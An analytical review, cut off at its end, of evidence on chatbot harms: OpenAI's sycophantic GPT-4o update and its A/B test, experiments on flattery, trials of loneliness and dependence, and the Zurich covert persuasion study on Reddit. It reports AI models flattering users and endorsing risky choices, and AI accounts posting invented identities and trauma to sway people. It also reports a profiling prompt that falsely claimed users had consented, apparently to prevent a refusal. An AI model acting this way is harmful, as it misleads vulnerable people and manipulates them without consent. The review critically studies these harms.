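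OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update that had measured well because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, and now calls that the wrong decision. In a blog post about OpenAI's account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered the company's biggest mistake to be trusting the metrics over the testers. It is usually sensible to prefer a large experiment to a few opinions only if both address the same question. Here the testers were judging the model's behaviour, while the A/B test measured how much users liked it.

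### Approval as a measure of harm

The A/B test may have measured approval accurately, but it had weak construct validity as a test for harm, because people can approve of an answer that is bad for them.

The way OpenAI trained the update made this worse. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. A model trained to earn users' approval will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

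Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gives each of two versions of a model to 100,000 users. In each group, 1,000 people are considering something dangerous, such as giving up a medicine they need, and hope for encouragement. The old version argues with them, and 50 go ahead and come to harm, compared with 200 in the group whose version encourages them.

| | Old version | New version |
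|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 99,000 other users | 70% | 74% |
| Approval among the 1,000 at risk | 50% | 80% |
| Average approval | 69.8% | 74.1% |
| People harmed | 50 | 200 |

Average approval rises by 4.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3.9 to 4.7, while the number of people harmed quadruples. A larger test would estimate approval more precisely but still not measure the harm. Analyzing the 1,000 people separately would be even more misleading, because their approval rises most. If all 200 people harmed changed their ratings to a thumbs-down, average approval would fall by at most 0.2 points.

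OpenAI had enough users to measure something closer to harm. After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety staff found possible signs of psychosis or mania in the conversations of 0.07% of users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An A/B test would need about 620,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth rise in that rate. Together, the two groups would make up about 0.25% of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported in the week of the rollback. But in the spring of 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

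OpenAI could also have asked people in the test about sycophancy. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference.

### Experiments on sycophantic replies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on whether people like sycophantic replies and how the replies affect their judgement. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic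 chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return for similar advice. In the live chats, sycophancy raised people's belief that they were in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as fair or objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery.

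The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of what users had done, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took "neutral" replies as agreement. In the live chats, the researchers also could not know who was at fault, and someone who has done nothing wrong may be right not to apologise.

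*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so this result does not refute theirs, but it suggests that the size of the harm depends heavily on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. For a release decision, the relevant comparison is between the new version and the one users already have.

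When 500 participants tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Over three weeks, people assigned to the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those assigned to the neutral one. Longer trials of loneliness and dependence examine this kind of effect more fully.

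Other experiments tested decisions and factual beliefs. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that in problem-solving tasks, a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' mistaken beliefs than a highly sycophantic one. The strongest evidence against general alarm comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without talking to an AI, after chatting with an ordinary AI model, or after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

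The ordinary model was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat, and it made answers to questions with a correct solution slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had expected the gap to widen. The extra-sycophantic model narrowed the gap less, but did not significantly widen it compared with no chat. The most likely explanation is that sycophantic advice still contains useful information. This is good evidence about ordinary choices after a chat of a few minutes, but weak evidence about a person in crisis who talks to ChatGPT for hours. An average over 1,510 people could also hide serious harm to a few.

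Conlon and Schwardmann also found that extra sycophancy made the chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) similarly found that people did not rate sycophantic versions of a model significantly higher than the default. Its 398 participants discussed policy or worked on emails with one of four versions, and with about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a modest difference. Participants found the version with instructions to be objective less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Yet when a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most sycophantic.

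These findings make HH's success harder to explain. If people dislike being corrected but gain little from more flattery than usual, an unusually sycophantic update should not have won. Users may have liked HH for other reasons, since the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and an A/B test of the whole update cannot show which part people preferred. Or training on users' ratings may produce the kind of flattery people reward, whereas an instruction to flatter produces a cruder kind. OpenAI could have distinguished these explanations by testing HH against a version without the new ratings score.

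### Whether full release worked as a test

A more favourable reading of the episode is that full release revealed a fault that the earlier checks could not. Users exposed it within two days, and because OpenAI hosted the model, it could restore the old version for everyone in about another day. Most people who received silly praise probably suffered no harm. OpenAI says that real-world use helps it find subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests miss.

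But OpenAI exposed far more people than it needed to. If only a fifth of its weekly users tried the update, that was 100 million people. Releasing it first to 1% of users would have cut the number at risk a hundredfold. A smaller release might have taken longer to reveal the fault, because complaints spread through social media, and people may recognise flattery more easily when they see strangers receiving the same praise. That is a reason to tell early users what they are testing and ask for their opinions, which requires far fewer than 100 million people.

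The reversal was also incomplete. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG, to keep its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. Company leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of the crises sycophancy caused, and the cases are not specific to HH. They do suggest that a full release is much better at revealing faults that users find ridiculous than faults that slowly draw in a vulnerable minority.

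### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce small updates and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. Volunteers who know they are testing a new version are more likely to report odd behaviour, but they may also be more enthusiastic about AI than most users.

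In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, because automated systems were flagging more of its content. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) describes this as the first such rollback it could identify. The rollback shows that OpenAI would reverse a release over a measured problem, though content flags would not necessarily catch sycophancy.

The most direct evidence of improvement is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a score that penalised sycophancy. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. This time OpenAI measured sycophancy itself, which is an improvement on measuring approval. But it published no absolute rates from the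 A/B tests, and if the graders in those tests missed the same kinds of sycophancy as the training score, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid only the kinds they recognise.

Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that a further update in October reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

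Evidence about the wider industry is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend in sycophancy over time. But in November 2026, Vladimir Gubailovsky of the Russian magazine TechInsider reported a Stanford study in which agreeing with users was one of three known weaknesses that had worsened. Averages can also hide higher rates in the conversations that matter most. In a passage Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude's conversations giving guidance on relationships and 38% of those on spirituality, and described these as exceptions.

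OpenAI's commercial incentives remained. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users complained that GPT-5 lacked the personality they had become attached to, and that the company quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Whether users returned daily was one of the measures on which HH had won its A/B test.

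## Trials of how chatbots affect their users over weeks

A few days of A/B testing is too short to reveal harms that build up slowly, such as loneliness or dependence on a chatbot, so researchers study these harms in randomized trials lasting several weeks. In some trials, they assign people to use a chatbot in a particular way, such as by voice instead of text. In others, they pay existing users to stop, then compare them with users who continue.

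### Assigned use: the MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States, gave them ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o, and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day.

The trial randomly assigned each participant to use text, a professional, rather distant voice, or a more expressive voice. It also let some participants discuss anything they liked, gave others a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and gave the rest an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The 981 people who completed the trial were spread over the nine resulting combinations, with about 109 in each.

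Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), socializing with real people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5), meaning compulsive use that disrupts the rest of a person's life.

The mode affected how long people talked to the chatbot. People using text averaged 4.35 minutes a day, those using the distant voice 5.56 and those using the expressive voice 6.16. The mode's effect on well-being is much less clear, because Fang and colleagues ran two analyses with different results. In one, they used all the weekly questionnaires, allowed for similarity among each person's answers, and found no significant effect of mode or topic on any of the four outcomes. In the other, they used only the final scores, adjusted for the initial ones, and found several effects. For example, people using the expressive voice scored 0.11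 points lower on emotional dependence than people using text.

The standard errors in the analysis of final scores are probably too small. The results table lists 981 participants but 4,896 degrees of freedom, which is what 4,905 rows of data would give, or five per person. If the software treated each person's five rows as five different people, the standard errors are too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Correcting them would leave only the expressive voice's effect on dependence clearly significant. With 16 such comparisons in the table, at least one result that strong would turn up about 16% of the time even if none of the effects were real.

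Both analyses also adjust for the time people spent with ChatGPT, which the voice modes had increased. Adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can undo the balance that random assignment creates. Six minutes a day was average for the expressive voice group but high for the text group, so the adjusted comparison matches average voice users with unusually keen text users.

Across all nine groups, loneliness fell by roughly 0.08 points over the four weeks, and people also socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since the trial had no group without a chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of an AI well-being tool at several universities, supports this warning, because students in its control group also became less lonely over the semester.

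### Heavy use and what the platform data add

Headlines focused on the finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use was associated with a rise of about 0.03 points in loneliness and 0.1 points in dependence.

Nobody assigned participants to heavy use, so this is a correlation. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a person whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also turn to ChatGPT more. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that participants who socialized less before the trial went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). The correlation between use and the change in socializing was −0.22,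 so differences in use account for about 5% of the variation in that change, whatever the cause. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, far less than people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

Phang and colleagues also examined ordinary ChatGPT use. They ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for emotional content, such as requests for support or expressions of affection, and surveyed 4,076 users. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, the majority almost never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users could therefore hide a serious problem among these few users.

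On OpenAI's platform, most classifiers detected emotional content three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which assigned participants to voice or text at random, text conversations contained more emotional content. The likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. Without the trial, OpenAI might have attributed the difference on the platform to the voice feature.

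Only 39% of the people who enrolled in the trial were in the final analysis. The researchers excluded, among others, people who skipped the daily task three days in a row or sent very few messages. If people stopped because the conversations upset them, the trial would miss the reactions it was designed to detect.

### A warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested a chatbot that behaved more like a companion. Their trial also lasted four weeks but was larger, with 2,028 British adults who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour by a controlled amount. With it they made five versions of Meta's Llama model, ranging from cold and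 formal to warm and eager for friendship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics, and gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who ran a short A/B test of warmth would therefore overestimate how much users would like it a month later. People with warm versions also reported more sadness when their conversations ended each week (by 6 points) and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future (by about 6 points).

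Warmth had no detectable effect on psychological health. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small average effect. People who discussed their emotional lives ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that those who had emotional conversations missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed, because they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between that group and the four-week trial.

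This trial has an important advantage over Fang and colleagues' in participant retention. Of the people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the end, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

The evidence of dependence is weaker. Kirk and colleagues sorted people into four profiles by whether they came to like the chatbot more or less and to want it more or less. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This is a pattern in survey answers, not a diagnosis, and with only four profiles, noise in the answers could put many people into any of them. Participants could also take extra time at the end to say goodbye to the chatbot. Overall, 44% did, but the rates for the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly.

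### Paying users to stop

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead tested the effects of giving up AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The one-day group had a similar task to the 14-day group, which the researchers hoped would make the two groups' expectations and dropout rates more alike.

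Of these users, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, with β = −0.10 (P = 0.03). Here β is the difference between the two groups' average changes, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the scores before the trial. If scores follow a bell curve, this effect would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, a change too small to detect without a control group. On the four-point scale that Fang and colleagues used, it would be about 0.08 points, the same as the fall they saw in people who were using ChatGPT every day.

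Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was −0.16 (P = 0.02). The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect had grown. The 14-day group still reported using AI less than the other group, so not everyone had gone back to their old habits.

People in the 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person and feeling better supported. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's abstract that they spent more time socializing. The overall difference was not significant (P = 0.077), although the gap between the groups widened significantly as the break went on. The break had no significant effect on mood, general well-being or hours worked.

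Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests for help that would otherwise bring people together, such as asking a relative for a recipe. When people in the 14-day group described how their social lives had changed, about 42% reported an improvement and about the same share reported little or no change. Only 8% explicitly mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI, so the explanation, though plausible, may account for only part of the effect.

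### How far to trust the deactivation result

Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. This requirement probably excluded people who depend on a chatbot for their work or who are strongly attached to one. The result therefore applies to people who can take a break fairly easily, and provides little evidence about the attached users critics worry about most.

Participants also knew whether they were taking a long break, and they reported their own loneliness, so those who expected life without AI to be more sociable may have remembered the fortnight that way. The lack of any effect on mood is some evidence against this, because people giving the expected answers would probably have reported feeling happier too. However, ChatGPT records did not clearly support the 14-day group's reports of using AI less after the trial. Among the 326 people across both groups who shared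 their records, the difference in use was not significant. The 14-day group may have overstated the reduction, or the records may have been too few and too variable to show a real difference.

Dropout was uneven. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the last survey of the trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the long break paid a bonus of $80 and the short one $5.71. Suppose that in both groups the people who dropped out had become less lonely than those who stayed, by *d* standard deviations. The one-day group lost more of them, so its remaining members would look too lonely by comparison, and the bias would be

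(0.257 − 0.141) × *d* ≈ 0.12*d*

To produce the whole effect of 0.10, *d* would have to be nearly 0.9, which is implausibly large. A *d* of 0.3 would account for about a third of it. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted the data to adjust for dropout and got similar estimates, though reweighting corrects only for differences they had measured.

Non-compliance, by contrast, would make the estimated effect too small. Of the people in the 14-day group who finished, 81% abstained completely. If the others gained nothing from their partial break, the effect on those who complied would be about 0.10/0.81, or 0.12. The extension could not detect other companies' AI apps on a phone, so it may also have missed some secret use.

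The larger problem is that the result may be due to chance. The researchers had registered loneliness and mood as separate hypotheses and did not correct for testing both. A simple correction would double the P value for loneliness to 0.056, just above the usual threshold. They also chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found, although their repeated surveys added some precision. At the precision they achieved, an estimate had to be about 0.09 or more to be significant in a two-sided test. If the true effect is 0.05, any significant result in the expected direction would overstate it by at least three-quarters.

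The result is therefore promising evidence of a small effect, but it needs a larger replication. The findings on in-person contact and social support make it more credible because they are in the same direction and remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. However, they come from the same self-reports and have the same weaknesses.

### Whether stopping reverses starting

Even a perfect deactivation trial would not show how lonely people would be if they had never used a chatbot. Let *S* be a long-term user's loneliness if they carry on, *Q* their loneliness after a two-week break and *N* their loneliness if they had never started. The total effect of using the chatbot is

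*S* − *N* = (*S* − *Q*) + (*Q* − *N*)

The trial estimates only *S* − *Q*. If years of asking ChatGPT for help have weakened someone's friendships, two weeks may be too short to repair them, and the trial will understate the harm. But people may also make a special effort to see friends because the two weeks are unusual. *Q* could then fall below *N*, and the trial would overstate the harm.

Zhao and colleagues found that the break helped people more if they had held a ChatGPT account for longer, which would fit a harm that builds up over years. But people who used ChatGPT for more minutes a day gained no more than lighter users. If heavy use made people lonely, heavy users should benefit most from stopping, so this result counts against that explanation of the correlation in Fang and colleagues' trial. The test is rough because it relied on people's own estimates of their daily use.

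Assigned-use trials do not measure *S* − *N* either. Nearly half of Fang and colleagues' participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, so assigning them five more minutes a day did not test the effect of starting. Zhao and colleagues point out that people who have never used AI are becoming harder to find, which will make trials of starting harder to run and trials of stopping more important.

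### Why the trials disagree

Some trials find that chatbots reduce loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* found that loneliness fell faster among students with the well-being tool than among those without it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a benefit from companion apps, and people who sent more messages became less lonely, whereas Fang and colleagues found the opposite pattern among heavy users. In the 2024 study, 23% of the companion group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group. If the people who left had found the companion useless, the benefit would look larger than it was, though the researchers tried to correct for this by matching participants on demographics.

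Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are set side by side.

| Trial | What it compared | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and different topics | 4 weeks | No clear effect on loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot | 4 weeks | No detectable effect on emotional or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | Less satisfaction with real interactions, no change in time with others |
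| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Well-being tool or control group | At least 6 weeks | Loneliness fell faster with the tool |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | 2 weeks | Loneliness fell slightly more after the long break |

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, everyone in the four-week groups talked to a chatbot for about the same time. If chatbots make people lonely by replacing human contact, warm and cold versions would do so equally, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. The trial's result is therefore compatible with Zhao and colleagues'. The same limitation applies to the sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which the difference in satisfaction was 0.2 standard deviations.

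The chatbot's purpose probably matters too. A tool designed to improve students' well-being may encourage them to meet people, while a general assistant answers users' questions, which removes a reason to ask someone else. Both kinds of chatbot could have the effects that the trials report.

None of these trials lasted long enough to show what happens over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with people. But only 37% answered the second survey, and users chose for themselves whether to keep using the service, so people whose lives were getting worse may have been more likely to stay on it.

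### Rare and severe outcomes

Neither kind of trial can determine whether chatbots cause suicide or psychosis. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would normally suffer such an outcome during a four-week trial, and that using a chatbot doubles the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 2.4 million people in each group. They would expect about 24 cases in the control group and 47 in the chatbot group, so detecting the risk would mean causing more than 20 suicides or psychotic episodes.

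Real trials also include safeguards that make such outcomes less likely. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and alert the researchers, and Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use. These precautions are necessary, but with them even a very large trial would not reproduce the situation of somebody who talks to a chatbot alone all night.

One alternative is to search real conversations for warning signs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15%, including some of the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Each group would be 150,000 people out of 100 million users, but about one person in a trial the size of Zhao and colleagues'.

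OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but warns that detectors for such rare conditions produce many false alarms. If the true figure were 0.05%, a detector that caught 80% of those users and wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else would also flag 0.07% of users in total, and more than four in ten of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI's estimates also have no comparison group, so they show how many users may need help but not how many the chatbot has harmed.

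Even an A/B test large enough to compare these signs between two model versions would not show how using either version compares with using no chatbot. Signs in conversations are also only a rough proxy for diagnoses or deaths.

Clinicians' reports on individual patients are another kind of evidence. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. Such a report can establish what a chatbot wrote and how the patient responded, but not whether the patient would have become just as ill without it. The order of events can also mislead, because a person in the early stages of mania may sleep less and talk more, including to a chatbot.

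In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) use such reports to propose that when a vulnerable person uses a chatbot intensively, its flattery and false statements strengthen their delusions. They call this mechanism provisional. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the literature, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Lawsuits are similarly limited as evidence. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites a family's case against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and says only that the chatbot's engaging style and weak safeguards "may have contributed".

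Individual cases still help developers decide what to test. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single message marking the turning point. If that is right, a safety test that scores one reply at a time will miss the problem, and developers should test how a chatbot behaves as a long conversation deteriorates.

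A case-control study would be a practical way to get stronger evidence. Researchers would compare the earlier chatbot use of people who had recently developed psychosis with that of similar people who had not. If 40% of the patients and 30% of the others had been heavy users, about 350 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, instead of the millions a trial would need. The researchers would have to establish that the heavy use began before the first symptoms. Chat records could help with this, but the researchers could not rule out that some other problem had led to both the heavy use and the psychosis.

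Developers can make changes with little downside without waiting for such a study. Training a chatbot not to endorse delusions takes nothing away from most users. OpenAI has also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for its future models. Stronger evidence of causation matters more for measures that would take something valuable away from many people, such as limiting how long adults may talk to a chatbot.

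## A covert persuasion experiment on Reddit and the question of consent

The people in the trials of chatbot use knew they were being studied, which can change how people behave. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided this problem by not telling the people they studied. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used accounts on Reddit, a site of discussion forums, to post AI-written arguments as though a person had written them. They wanted to know how often AI could change people's minds outside a controlled setting.

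The researchers chose r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million members. A user posts an opinion there and invites others to argue against it. If a reply leads the poster to reconsider, the poster awards it a public point called a "delta". The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content. The researchers told the moderators in March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April 2025 in a statement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

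### How the experiment worked

According to the anonymous draft results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an AI model first discarded posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI models that wrote the replies received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's probable gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

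For each post, the AI wrote 16 possible replies and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The profiling model's instructions, published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that users had given informed consent. The researchers may have included this claim to stop the model from refusing. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) highlights a planned prompt that allowed the AI to make up a persona and past experiences.

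The accounts posted invented experiences. In different comments, the AI claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used another AI model to classify 1,532 comments that the moderators had released, and found a first-person claim to some identity in 42.9% of them, though this category includes ordinary claims about a job as well as invented trauma. The experiment therefore tested AI-written arguments combined with false testimony. This is realistic, since a propagandist would also lie, but the results don't show how persuasive the arguments would have been without the lies.

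### The results and their withdrawal

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts, excluded the deleted ones, and analysed the remaining 478. Their main outcome was the share of comments that earned a delta.

| Comments | Earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among expert users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 98th |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 96th |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 75th |
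| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | Not applicable |

The experts were people who had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment and had already earned at least 30 deltas when that year began. The draft concludes that AI surpassed all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness.

The university initially opposed suppressing the results and told the moderators that the project "yields important insights" and that its risks were minimal. After the public outcry, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the dataset, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

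Outsiders therefore cannot reconcile the published figures. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%, whereas the draft's three conditions average nearly 15%. The lower figure may include comments on deleted posts, or second and third replies in the same discussion, but only the researchers' own records could show why the rates differ.

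### What the draft could show if it is accurate

The comparison with humans was not randomized. The researchers randomly assigned each post a type of AI reply, but they assigned no posts to a human reply. Their human baseline was the success rate of ordinary users' direct replies to posts, which could include low-effort, one-line remarks. But the AI submitted the best of 16 attempts, and only on posts it had enough knowledge to answer. The researchers did check that replying quickly did not explain the AI's advantage. Comparing the AI with experts is fairer, but experts also choose which posts to answer, and they may prefer difficult ones. A better design would have recruited experienced members and randomly assigned each post to one of them or to the AI.

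Of the 1,061 posts, 583 (55%) were deleted. People who delete a post may be less likely to have been persuaded, so leaving these posts out could inflate the AI's success rate. If the three conditions were equally large, the remaining 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI's success rate would still have been 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, more than twice the human baseline.

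Random assignment does support comparisons between the AI conditions, each of which had about 160 posts. Personalized replies did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +10. Profiling people without permission, one of the most criticised parts of the experiment, therefore had no detectable benefit. The community-aligned model did about 8 points worse than the generic one, with an interval from about 0.5 to 15. The experiment's best-supported finding, though not the one that made the news, may be that training a model on successful comments made it less persuasive.

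A delta also doesn't necessarily mean a changed mind. In an example in the draft, a user who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects gave one delta for being shown factors they had ignored and another for the suggestion that all teachers should earn more. The user may have kept most of their original opinion. Posters award deltas in public, on a forum dedicated to open-mindedness, and nobody asked them privately what they believed before the discussion or a month afterwards. Human commenters earn deltas for small concessions too, so this problem affects the comparison between the AI and humans less than it affects claims about how much the AI changed people's opinions.

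According to Jaidka and Ahmed, forum members objected that some of the other accounts may have been automated too. If a share *b* of the comments in the human baseline came from bots that never earned a delta, the true human rate would be 2.7% / (1 − *b*), and *b* would have to be about 84% for humans to match the generic AI. Bots among the commenters therefore probably can't explain the gap. Bots among the posters would be a more serious problem, because a delta awarded by a program is not evidence that anybody was persuaded.

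The draft also claims that AI botnets could blend into online communities, because no user complained that the accounts seemed to be AI. But Reddit's detection systems caught many of the accounts. Of the 34 accounts the researchers disclosed, Reddit removed 21 itself, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment.

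### Persuasion trials with consent

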